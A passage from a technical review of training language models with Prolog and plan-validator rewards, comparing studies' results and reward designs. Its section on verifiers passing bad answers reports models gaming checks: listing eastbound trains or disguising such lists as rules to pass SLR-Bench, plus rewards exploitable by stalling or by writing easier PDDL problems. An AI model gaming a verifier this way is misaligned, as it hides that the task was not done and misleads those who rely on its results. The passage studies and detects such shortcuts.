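A score can rise because fewer programs are broken or because more of the working ones are correct. Pennino and colleagues don't report the two effects separately, but their one-shot results allow a rough estimate, because the worked example shows the model how to write Prolog and use the tags without solving the next problem. The table gives pass@4 for the 7-billion-parameter model before training and after 1,500 steps with the length reward and no KL penalty.

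| Test | No example, before | No example, after | One example, before | One example, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in Prolog | 0.637 | 0.882 | 0.814 | 0.893 |
| GSM-Symbolic, one added clause | 0.469 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.803 |
| GSM-Symbolic, two added clauses | 0.298 | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.717 |
| GSM8K in Lisp | 0.572 | 0.871 | 0.811 | 0.868 |

Without an example, training raised the model's score from 0.298 to 0.673, which Pennino and colleagues cite as evidence of genuine symbolic reasoning. But a single example raised the untrained model's score to 0.588, more than three quarters of the way, so most of the gain from training probably came from learning how to write the program. When both models had an example, the trained model scored 0.129 higher. That difference is a better estimate of the improvement in solving problems, though some of it may come from a further drop in syntax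 errors.

For SLR, the judge's syntax score allows a similar estimate. Before training, 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's rules were syntactically valid, and it solved the equivalent of 3.8 levels. If all its rules had been valid, and correct as often as the valid ones were, it would have solved about 4.8. After training, all its rules were valid and it solved 8.7. Valid syntax can therefore account for about a fifth of the gain, and the rest comes from better rules.

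In the answer-set study, the model translates the clues and the solver finds the answer, so the gains are in translation. The smaller models' gains also depended on the prompt. With a different, six-step series of prompts, Llama-3.1 8B still solved none of the 74 puzzles after fine-tuning, and Qwen3 8B fell from 31% to 24%.

### What carried over to other tasks?

GSM-Symbolic problems closely resemble the training problems, so success on them shows that the 7-billion model had not simply memorized the training set. Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming tasks solved in many languages, tests the models on less similar problems. Pennino and colleagues chose 20 of its tasks, including quicksort, the Towers of Hanoi and placing queens on a chessboard. The 1.5-billion model solved none at first and reached a pass@4 of 0.20 within 500 steps. The 7-billion model gained 0.20, or four tasks,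 with an example in its prompt. These results come from the original training method, and Pennino and colleagues report none for the improved model. The tasks are also standard exercises, so the models had probably seen solutions to many of them before this training.

Pennino and colleagues trained separate models with a Lisp interpreter, which shows that the method works for a second language. They did not test whether a model trained on Prolog writes better Lisp, so the Lisp results don't show transfer between languages.

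Helff and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned Llama model on other benchmarks. On SLR-Homes, a set of 500 similar puzzles about houses, its score rose from 10.3% to 42.3%. The gains were mostly smaller on tests that don't involve Prolog. Its score rose from 63.3% to 66.1% on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 42.6% to 59.7% on MMLU's high-school statistics questions. It rose from 25.5% to 32.1% on CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships, and from 30.1% to 31.0% on LogiQA, a test of logical arguments.

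Training Qwen3-8B on the same kind of data did not reproduce the largest of these gains. Its score on SLR-Bench rose from 4.6 to 7.9 levels, but its SLR-Homes score rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%, and its statistics score stayed at 18.1%. Guessing would give about 25% on the four-option statistics questions, so the test setup probably did not suit this model. The two models finished with similar scores on SLR-Homes, which suggests that Llama had mainly learned to handle a type of puzzle that Qwen already could.

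Helff and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on unrelated material, so some of the gains outside SLR may come from fine-tuning in general. They report only SLR-Bench results for the small model they trained with rewards from the Prolog judge.

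## What do models learn when a plan validator supplies the feedback?

As a source of training feedback, a plan validator has two advantages over a Prolog interpreter: it needs no stored answer, and its error reports can name the failed action and the missing fact. Researchers have used these reports as training text and to compute numerical rewards. With both methods, models write far more valid plans in the domains they trained on, but small models have mostly failed in new domains.

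### Training on VAL's comments

Verma and colleagues applied their method, PDDL-Instruct, to Llama-3-8B and GPT-4. It begins with an explanation phase, in which the model receives a domain, a problem and a plan, and learns to explain why each action is or isn't allowed. Some plans are deliberately wrong. For instance, they contain an action whose precondition isn't met, or stop before reaching the goal.

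In the feedback phase that follows, the model writes its own plans as alternating states and actions, from the starting state to the final one. For each action, it lists the preconditions, marks whether each is true in the current state, lists the facts the action adds and deletes, and writes out the next state. VAL checks the plan, and the training script updates the weights on the individual steps and then on whole plans. The updated model writes new plans for the next round. Verma and colleagues allowed at most 10 rounds in some runs and 15 in others. In the final test, VAL graded the model's plans but gave it no feedback.

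### What checks the written states?

VAL can't check the states in such a chain directly, because its input is a list of actions. It computes every state for itself, so a plan can pass even if the model described each state wrongly. Verma and colleagues therefore add a comparison of their own. A program applies the action to the model's previous state, and the training loss counts the facts on which the result differs from s_i, the next state that the model wrote:

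$$d(s_i, s_i^{expected}) = |s_i \setminus s_i^{expected}| + |s_i^{expected} \setminus s_i|$$

In one of their examples, block c sits on block b, and block a is alone on the table. After `pick-up a`, the correct state is `on c b`, `ontable b`, `clear c`, `holding a`. If a model's predicted state kept `clear a` and left out `clear c`, its distance from the correct state would be 2. Computing the next state gives an exact label for every step, which is also why *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses planning problems to build data for models that score reasoning steps.

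VAL's check of the step adds a further 0.1 to the loss if a precondition is false. Each wrong fact adds 1, so the state comparison influences this part of the training much more than VAL does. The comparison also starts from the state the model wrote one step earlier, so a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, such as wrongly recording that the hand is empty, adds nothing to the count of wrong facts.

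The paper leaves parts of its training procedure unclear. Its pseudocode calls `VAL-step` with a state, an action and the next state, which is not VAL's normal input. A script could give VAL a one-action plan, with the earlier state as the starting point and the later one as the goal. But a goal normally lists only facts that must be true, so a model that left a fact out of the later state would still pass. The paper also takes the gradient of the fact count, although a count of facts in generated text doesn't change smoothly as the weights change. Training on the count would need another method, such as treating it as a reward, and the paper doesn't describe one.

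### How much did the comments add?

Verma and colleagues tested their models on 100 tasks from each of three domains in PlanBench, a planning benchmark for language models. Mystery Blocksworld is the ordinary blocks world with its meaningful names replaced. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes move packages between locations. The table gives the percentage of valid plans. Where training included the feedback phase, the limit was 15 rounds.

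| Model | Domain | Untrained | Explanation phase only | Feedback phase only (detailed) | Both phases, binary feedback | Both phases, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 72 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3 | Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 17 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama-3 | Logistics | 11 | 23 | 45 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | Mystery Blocksworld | 3 | 17 | 19 | 44 | 59 |
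| GPT-4 | Logistics | 6 | 27 | 51 | 69 | 78 |

The paper's headline figure of 94% is Llama-3's score in Blocksworld, while its average over the three domains is 79%. In Blocksworld, the prepared explanations alone raised Llama-3's score from 28% to 78%. The rounds with VAL helped most in Logistics, where they raised its score from 23% to 79%.

Detailed feedback beat binary feedback by 5 to 15 points in all 12 of the paper's comparisons (two models, three domains and two limits on rounds). However, the sample prompt for binary feedback contains more than the "valid" or "invalid" verdict it is supposed to give. It also includes VAL's trace of the plan, which lists the facts each action adds and deletes and names the action that failed. The detailed prompt adds the missing fact and a written explanation of the steps. If these samples are typical, the experiment measures the value of those two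 additions and provides little evidence about what a model can learn from a verdict alone.

The explanations can be wrong. In one sample, the goal is block a on block b and b on block c. The explanation's plan is to pick up a, stack it on b, and then pick up b. VAL would reject that plan because b isn't clear once a is on top of it.

Raising the limit from 10 to 15 rounds added between 2 and 11 points in every setting. It also allowed up to 50% more training, so the extra feedback itself may not have caused the gain.

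### Giving credit to plans that fail

VAL's verdict can also serve as a reward, but on its own it gives no signal when every plan in a group fails. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, dealt with this by comparing each failed plan with a reference plan. Their reward is

$$R(P_g, P_r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_g \text{ is valid} \\ \dfrac{|LCCS(P_g, P_r)|}{|P_r|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

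Here P_g is the model's plan, P_r is the reference plan, and LCCS (longest contiguous common subsequence) is the longest unbroken run of actions they share. If the reference is A B C D E F G and the model writes A B B C E F G, the longest shared run is E F G, and the reward is 3/7. Two failed plans can now earn different rewards, so training can favour the one that looks more like a solution.

The researchers had already fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model, on tasks described in ordinary language from eight domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. The model solved 99.3% of new tasks in that range but only 34.8% of tasks with plans of 17 to 32 actions. After reinforcement learning on a tenth of the longer tasks, it solved 41.5% of the rest, compared with 37.7% after supervised fine-tuning on the same tenth. Practice on longer plans explains nearly half of the improvement. The rest came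 from reinforcement learning, but the main results include no run with VAL's verdict as the only reward, so they don't isolate the effect of the shared-run formula.

The formula measures how closely a plan resembles one reference plan, which is an imperfect guide to progress. A failed plan that closely follows a different solution may earn almost nothing. A plan that copies the whole reference and then undoes the goal with one more action earns 7/7, the same as a valid plan.

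Other researchers score failures by type. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, base the score on VAL's error report. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, and members of the same group in a follow-up, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, also penalize plans that break a safety constraint, a rule that the plan has to obey on the way to the goal. One such rule requires a certain block to be on the table at some point before another block is. All three projects use GRPO with the following rewards:

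| Outcome | Belcamino and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Legal actions, but goal missed | +0.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safety constraint broken | not used | −0.9 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| False precondition | −0.1 | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Unreadable output | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Belcamino and colleagues' scheme scores an unreadable output 0.1 higher than a readable plan with a false precondition. GRPO can enlarge this small difference, as it can with Prolog timeouts. Their model writes three plans for each task. If two have false preconditions and the third is unreadable, the unreadable one gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as a valid plan would get alongside two failures with equal scores. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this. It had already learned to write readable plans before reinforcement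 learning began, and its plans kept the right syntax even in unfamiliar domains.

Fan and colleagues give unreadable outputs the lowest score and assign a range of scores to each other type of failure. A plan that violates a precondition or constraint scores higher the later the error occurs, and a plan that misses the goal scores higher the more goal facts it achieves. They require that the ranges not overlap, but their published ranges do. An illegal plan whose error comes nine tenths of the way through scores −0.33, while a legal plan that achieves none of the goal scores −0.4. Scoring by when the error occurs also rewards stalling, because a robot that picks up a block and puts it down a few times before making the same mistake fails later and scores higher.

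Xu and colleagues separate the ranges and measure progress with a planner. If d_init is the length of the shortest plan from the start to the goal, and d_res is the length of the shortest plan from the state where the model's plan failed, progress is

$$\phi = \frac{d_{init} - d_{res}}{d_{init} + d_{res}}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Picking up a block and putting it back leaves d_res unchanged, so stalling no longer helps. The price is that the training script has to solve a planning problem for every readable plan that fails, which can take far longer than validating the plan. If the planner runs out of time, the plan gets the lowest score in its range.

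### Results with VAL rewards in familiar domains

Belcamino and colleagues tested how much a VAL reward adds to ordinary supervised training. They generated 4,000 tasks in each of ten domains used in the 2023 International Planning Competition, used a planner to produce a reference plan for each task, and checked the plans with VAL. They then trained four versions of Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open-weight model.

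The baseline learned to reproduce the reference plans over three epochs (passes through the training data). For the "renamed" version, the researchers replaced the names of actions, facts and objects with symbols such as `a_0` and `p_3`, using new symbols for every task. For the "compact" version, they removed the step times, brackets and end marker from the plans, then restored them before VAL checked the output. The "VAL reward" version trained for one supervised epoch in the compact format, then one epoch of reinforcement learning.

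The table shows the percentage of valid plans on 100 new tasks per domain.

| Domain | Baseline, 1 epoch | Baseline, 3 epochs | Renamed | Compact | VAL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 84 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 99 | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 96 | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 80 | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 58 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 6 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
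| Maintenance | 86 | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 10 | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 27 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 74 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Average | 62.0 | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

With the VAL reward, the model improved from 51.9% to about 80% in half an epoch of reinforcement learning. It needed supervised training first, because the original model produced too few valid plans to reward. An epoch of reinforcement learning also took about five times as long as a supervised one, on two GPUs instead of one, so the method saved no time overall. However, it does not need a reference plan for every task, which could matter where planners are slow.

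Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the reward reversed almost all of the compact format's harm in Blocksworld (from 4% to 92%) but hurt performance in Parking (from 62% to 14%). These comparisons are uneven because the compact model had three supervised epochs and the rewarded model had one. The baseline scored only 10% in Parking after one epoch, so the reward probably failed to teach that domain rather than making the model forget it. At a 10% success rate, all three attempts in a group fail about 73% of the time. In Blocksworld, the baseline went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over its three epochs, so any single checkpoint's score there is unreliable.

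The changes in notation also affected some domains much more than others. Renaming lowered performance by 11.5 points on average, mostly because Maintenance fell from 98% to 0%. Over the other nine domains, the model averaged 79.3% with renaming, compared with 81.2% for the baseline. Blocksworld and Floor-tile account for the entire loss from the compact format, and the other eight domains improved slightly on average. Belcamino and colleagues take the results as evidence that the model's ability depends on surface form. A change of notation can evidently ruin performance in a particular domain, but it had little effect in most domains. Each result comes from a single training run.

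### What the safety rewards changed

Fan and colleagues trained larger models on Blocksworld, Ferry, Grippers and Spanner. Qwen3-14B solved an average of 87% of test tasks across the four domains after supervised training and 95.5% after GRPO. The share of its plans that broke a safety constraint fell from 4% to 0.5% (from eight to one on 200 tasks). Llama-8B's success rate rose from 72% to 85.5%, and its share of unsafe plans fell from 6.5% to 2%. The tasks were small, with three to six blocks in Blocksworld.

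A safety constraint teaches a model little if the obvious plan already satisfies it. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only tasks in which the constraint ruled out a planner's original plan and another valid plan remained. They compared three sets of supervised training data of equal size for Qwen3-4B:

| Training plans | Success | Goal-reaching plans that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 3.5% | 80.0% |
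| Constraints, half of which changed the plan | 53.0% | 5.4% |
| Constraints that always changed the plan | 59.0% | 0.8% |

The difference between 53% and 59% could be chance on 200 test tasks, but the difference between training with and without constraints is far too large to be chance. GRPO then raised the success rates of three models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters from 59%, 62% and 67% to 70.5%, 74% and 76%. After supervised training alone, at most 1% of each model's plans failed because of a broken constraint, so the safety part of the reward had little to improve. Nearly all the gain came from fewer plans with false preconditions, which fell from 36.5% to 25% of plans for the 4-billion-parameter model.

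Xu and colleagues also ran plans on a desktop robot arm. The verifier accepted 19 of the 30 plans that the GRPO-trained model proposed, and the arm completed 14 of those 19. The other five failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack, problems that the symbolic rules did not cover.

### Planning in an unseen domain

Belcamino and colleagues also tested all four versions of their model on Rover and Briefcase, two competition domains left out of the training data. Each version solved 0 of the 500 tasks. The plans had correct syntax and used suitable objects, and relatively few broke a precondition. They mostly looped or took actions that brought them no closer to the goal.

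Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their supervised model solved none of the tasks in two unseen domains, Hanoi and Storage. When they shuffled the order of the descriptions during training and had the model write out each action's preconditions and effects, all of its plans in those domains were executable, but none reached the goal. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined the internal activity of a fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters. On unfamiliar tasks, that activity still indicated which actions were valid, although the model planned very poorly. The study could not establish whether the model uses that information when it plans. Together, these results suggest that knowledge of which actions are valid carries over to new tasks more easily than the ability to choose actions that lead to a goal.

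Reinforcement learning using only tasks from familiar domains raised the score of Huang and colleagues' model on unseen domains from 0% to 12.5%, or about 50 of 400 tasks. The gain was fragile, since a model that had also learned to mark its own mistakes stayed at 0% on unseen domains after the same training. Every model scored 0% on Blocksworld and Logistics tasks with misleading names. On these tasks, the supervised model often repeated actions from its training domains regardless of the task.

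Verma and colleagues, by contrast, write that PDDL-Instruct generalizes across domains. The table shows what each study held out.

| Study | Training domains | Domains held out | Valid plans in held-out domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | no list; sample prompts use Blocksworld | none named | no result |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 | Hanoi, Storage | 0%; 12.5% with reinforcement learning |
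| Belcamino and colleagues | 10 | Rover, Briefcase | 0% for every version |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 | none | no result |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 | none | no result |

Verma and colleagues describe their test domains as unseen, but they report results only for Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld and Logistics, and their sample prompts for both training phases come from Blocksworld. Their evidence for generalization is that scores rose in all three domains. Mystery Blocksworld comes closest to a real test because its names are unfamiliar, but it has the same rules as Blocksworld, and they don't say whether the training data included it. Their 94% and Belcamino and colleagues' 0% measure different abilities, so the two results don't contradict each other.

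Fan and colleagues also claim cross-domain generalization. They define it as producing safe, successful plans in every domain of a given collection, but they trained on all four domains in theirs. Qwen3-14B, trained only on PDDL, did handle new input formats, solving 84% of the same tasks when they were written in ordinary language and 92.5% in JSON.

Belcamino and colleagues tested only one small model, on only two unseen domains, and they suggest that a larger model or more varied training domains might give better results.

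### Newer results and larger models

One way to improve transfer is to leave the search to a planner. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) trains a model to choose which of 21 specialized agents should revise a PDDL description next, while the planner Fast Downward searches for the plan. The researchers held out four of eleven domains from training. The success rate in those four was within about 5 percentage points of the rate in the training domains on PlanBench-style tasks, and within about 8 points on classical planning tasks. The model still had trouble with domains whose vocabulary was far from its training, such as Mystery Blocksworld.

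In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) also used Fast Downward, but as a source of rewards. Qwen2.5-7B wrote both PDDL files and earned a reward if the planner could solve them. A model can exploit such a reward by writing an easier problem than the one in the prompt. The researchers added a "judge" score to the reward, but they trained the judge to predict whether the planner would succeed, which does not directly show whether the files match the prompt. The final model solved 70.8% of PlanBench tasks, and 66.3% of its outputs were both solvable and faithful to the description.

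Without further training, the same model answered 90% of questions in ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, and solved 48% of trip-planning problems. GPT-4o scored 66% and 8% with step-by-step prompting. These tests show transfer to other kinds of reasoning but not to new PDDL domains. The main results also omit Qwen2.5-7B's scores before training, so it is unclear how much of the performance came from the rewards.

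How a network receives the domain's rules also matters. *GADAR* (2026) describes a planner, not a language model, that passes messages between related parts of a task. Its developers left out one domain at a time during training. The network solved an average of 22.6% of tasks in the missing domain, and 68% in Visitall, the best case the paper highlights. A version that recognized symbols by their identity solved 0%. Another version, which had the full domain description but lacked the added links that help the network use it, averaged 0.6%.

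Large general-purpose models have done much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave such models 360 new tasks from eight competition domains and checked the plans with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-5 solved 205, while the strongest of three conventional planners, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 234. In the Rovers domain, Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks and GPT-5 solved 14. Belcamino and colleagues' models solved none of their Rover tasks, although the two task sets differ in size and prompt.

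Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini still solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognized four of the domains, so it may have drawn on examples from its training. It never identified the other four, which included Rovers, but across those four it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names. The experiment shows that a language model can plan without familiar names, which none of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned models could do. It doesn't establish transfer to a new domain, because the models may well have trained on these domains.

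Some general models now have little room to improve on PlanBench, the benchmark on which PDDL-Instruct reached 94%. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without a special planning system, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench task sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and Logistics.

The larger models compare less favourably in Xu and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% of the safety-constrained tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31%, both well below the small fine-tuned models. But every model had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000 tokens of reasoning on a single one of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning helps a model that must answer at once, but it is a poor measure of what the larger models can do.

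More varied training domains might help small models plan in new ones. *Reasoning Core* (2026) generates random PDDL domains so that a model can't rely on patterns specific to a few familiar ones. The paper reports no reinforcement learning on these domains, and the effect of combining them with VAL rewards is unknown.

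## What happens when the verifier passes bad answers or rejects good ones?

A false positive is a bad output that the verifier passes, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, one mistake can change every answer's advantage. Suppose a model writes four wrong programs and the verifier passes one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the program that passed gets an advantage of +1.73. If the model writes four correct programs and the verifier rejects one, that program gets −1.73. With an accurate verifier, every program in both groups would have had an advantage of 0. False positives therefore tend to matter most on problems the model can't solve, and false negatives on problems it has already mastered.

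### Listing the trains instead of finding a rule

A false positive can come from something the check leaves out. The train puzzles in SLR-Bench ask for a Prolog rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, use a puzzle with two trains to show how a model can avoid finding one:

```
has_car(train0, car0).
has_car(train1, car1).
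car_color(car0, red).
car_color(car1, blue).
```

Train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound. A suitable answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

The fact `eastbound(train0).` also passes. The Prolog check tests only whether the program entails `eastbound` for every eastbound train and for no westbound one, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. On one larger puzzle, instead of the pattern behind the labels that the prompt required, GPT-5 mini wrote such a list, from `eastbound(train0).` to `eastbound(train9).`

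GPT-5 produced a disguised version, in which the semicolon means "or":

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1) ; ... ; has_car(T, car10_1).
```

This is written as a rule about cars, but each car belongs to only one train, so naming the car identifies the train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal such shortcuts as well as to find them. The example doesn't establish that, since a model might write a rule simply because the prompt asks for one.

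### Renaming the trains

To detect both versions, Helff and colleagues use a method they call Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. A script renames every train and car, so that `train0` becomes `t1` and `car0` becomes `c1`, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and checks the model's original output against the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it doesn't include `t1`. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The method needs only the final output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

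The table shows how many shortcuts some of the tested models took, out of 250 tasks in each tier. The last column gives the share of hard tasks that each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
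| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Under the ordinary check, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hard tier, well ahead of GPT-5's 50%, but it scores 3% after renaming.

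Shortcuts were much more common on difficult puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the paper's full table, but GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer: 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. The share of hard puzzles it properly solved rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at high, so the extra reasoning produced more real rules as well as more lists.

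Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but the table only partly supports this. They mark the GPT-5 models' RLVR training as presumed. OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B had RLVR training but took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took 13 in 1,000 tasks. Three Ministral models without RLVR took none, but 39% to 53% of their outputs were not valid Prolog, which left them fewer chances to pass any check.

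### Two runs that differ only in the verifier

Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by training two copies of the same OLMo-3-7B model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. One copy's reward came from the ordinary check and the other's from the renamed check. The maximum reward was 10.

In the run rewarded by the ordinary check, the model's scores on the ordinary and renamed checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. If every pass earned 10 points and every failure none, about 35% of the outputs at that point were passing only because they named particular trains or cars. In the run rewarded by the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

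The two runs had the same starting model, data and settings, which suggests that the verifier caused the difference. But this was only one pair of runs, with one small model on one kind of puzzle. The result also doesn't explain GPT-5 nano's shortcuts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training included this kind of check.

### What renaming misses

Renaming can't expose an overfitted rule that mentions no particular object. The renamed puzzle has exactly the same structure as the original, so such a rule gives every train the same label as before. Writing Φ for the renaming, B for the background facts and H for the rule, we have

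$$B \cup H \models eastbound(t) \iff \Phi(B) \cup H \models eastbound(\Phi(t))$$

for every train t, as long as H contains none of the renamed names and doesn't inspect their spelling.

Suppose the intended rule is "has a long car", and each train in the puzzle has one car:

| Train | Car | Label |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | long, red | eastbound |
| train1 | long, blue | eastbound |
| train2 | short, green | westbound |
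| train3 | short, yellow | westbound |

A model could list the colours instead of the trains:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), (car_color(C, red) ; car_color(C, blue)).
```

This rule passes both checks, but it would wrongly label a new train with a long green car as westbound. In a bigger puzzle, a model could describe every eastbound train separately by its attributes and still pass. The near-zero gap in the second training run is therefore evidence only about names. Helff and colleagues don't report how well either model's rules worked on new trains.

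Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, studied a similar task in which models can't name objects. Each problem presents several small "worlds" of objects, with some objects labelled, and asks for a single logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in all of them. The formula may use properties, relations, "and", "or" and quantifiers. Models still found long formulas that fitted the worlds they saw by splitting the objects into cases and using accidental regularities. On new worlds, short formulas did far better than long ones. In a version of the task that hides some of the facts, GPT-5.4 found an acceptable formula for 93.5% of problems, but for only 64% when the formula could be at most 25 symbols longer than the intended one.

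Held-out trains would catch many such rules. The program that generates the puzzles can also produce and label new trains on which to test the model's answer. A plain list would fail on every new eastbound train. If an overfitted rule mislabels a fraction e of new trains, it survives n of them with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

A rule that misclassifies 10% of trains has about a 3% chance of classifying all 32 new ones correctly, while a rule that misclassifies 1% has about a 72% chance.

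But held-out trains can also cause false negatives. In the puzzle above, "red or blue" and "long" both fit the four trains, so a model can't tell which is intended. If it picks the wrong one, it would lose the reward for a reasonable guess. The puzzle therefore has to rule out the obvious alternatives first. To do this, Batzoglou keeps a pool of about 1,500 candidate formulas and adds a new world to a fully observed problem only if it eliminates at least one candidate that fits all the earlier worlds.

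Limiting the rule's length takes less work than adding new examples, but it would also reject some correct rules that are clumsily written. The checker should also shuffle the facts, because a Prolog program can select trains by their position in the file, and renaming doesn't change the order.

### Correct answers that earn nothing

False negatives often come from faulty answer comparison. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four configurations of programs that compare mathematical answers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one widely used configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. A Prolog script that compares printed text can make the same mistakes, and removing stray characters before the comparison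 is an easy fix.

One of Xin's four programs was right whenever it returned a verdict, but it returned one on only 87.3% of the rewritten answers and ended in errors on the rest. A training script that scores a missing verdict as 0 would treat the rest as wrong answers. Xin recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections, and a training script could do the same and leave those answers out of the update. But if it always left out timeouts, training would not discourage programs that fail to finish.

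The same program also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected off-by-one answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 but accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. A tolerance is the usual way to handle rounding errors in decimals, and this one would have been harmless on small numbers.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested rule-based checkers on actual model outputs, which, unlike rewritten answers, show how often models write in an unexpected form. The checkers recognized 86% of correct answers on average. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model that reviews the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that this review raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% and added 6% to the time per training step. The small model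 can also make mistakes, and its false-positive rate is unreported.

A wrong stored answer causes both kinds of error, because the verifier rejects the right answer and rewards the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced stored answers with mistakes the model tends to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Mellgren and colleagues found 14 wrong answers in GSM8K, about 0.2% of the problems they checked, so these errors probably did little harm.

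False negatives that affect a whole class of problems are more serious. If a plan validator crashed on every plan in some domain and the script scored each crash as 0, no plan in that domain would earn a reward, so the model couldn't learn from those problems.

### When errors only slow learning

Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random. It passes a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻. If r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

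$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (ρ⁻ = 0.1). If a pass earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average and a correct one 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the training signal depends mainly on the difference between these averages, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ = 0.7.

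*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers or rejects correct ones. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If J is positive, training still moves toward correct answers, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is 0, the verdicts carry no information and learning stalls. If J is negative, the model gets worse.

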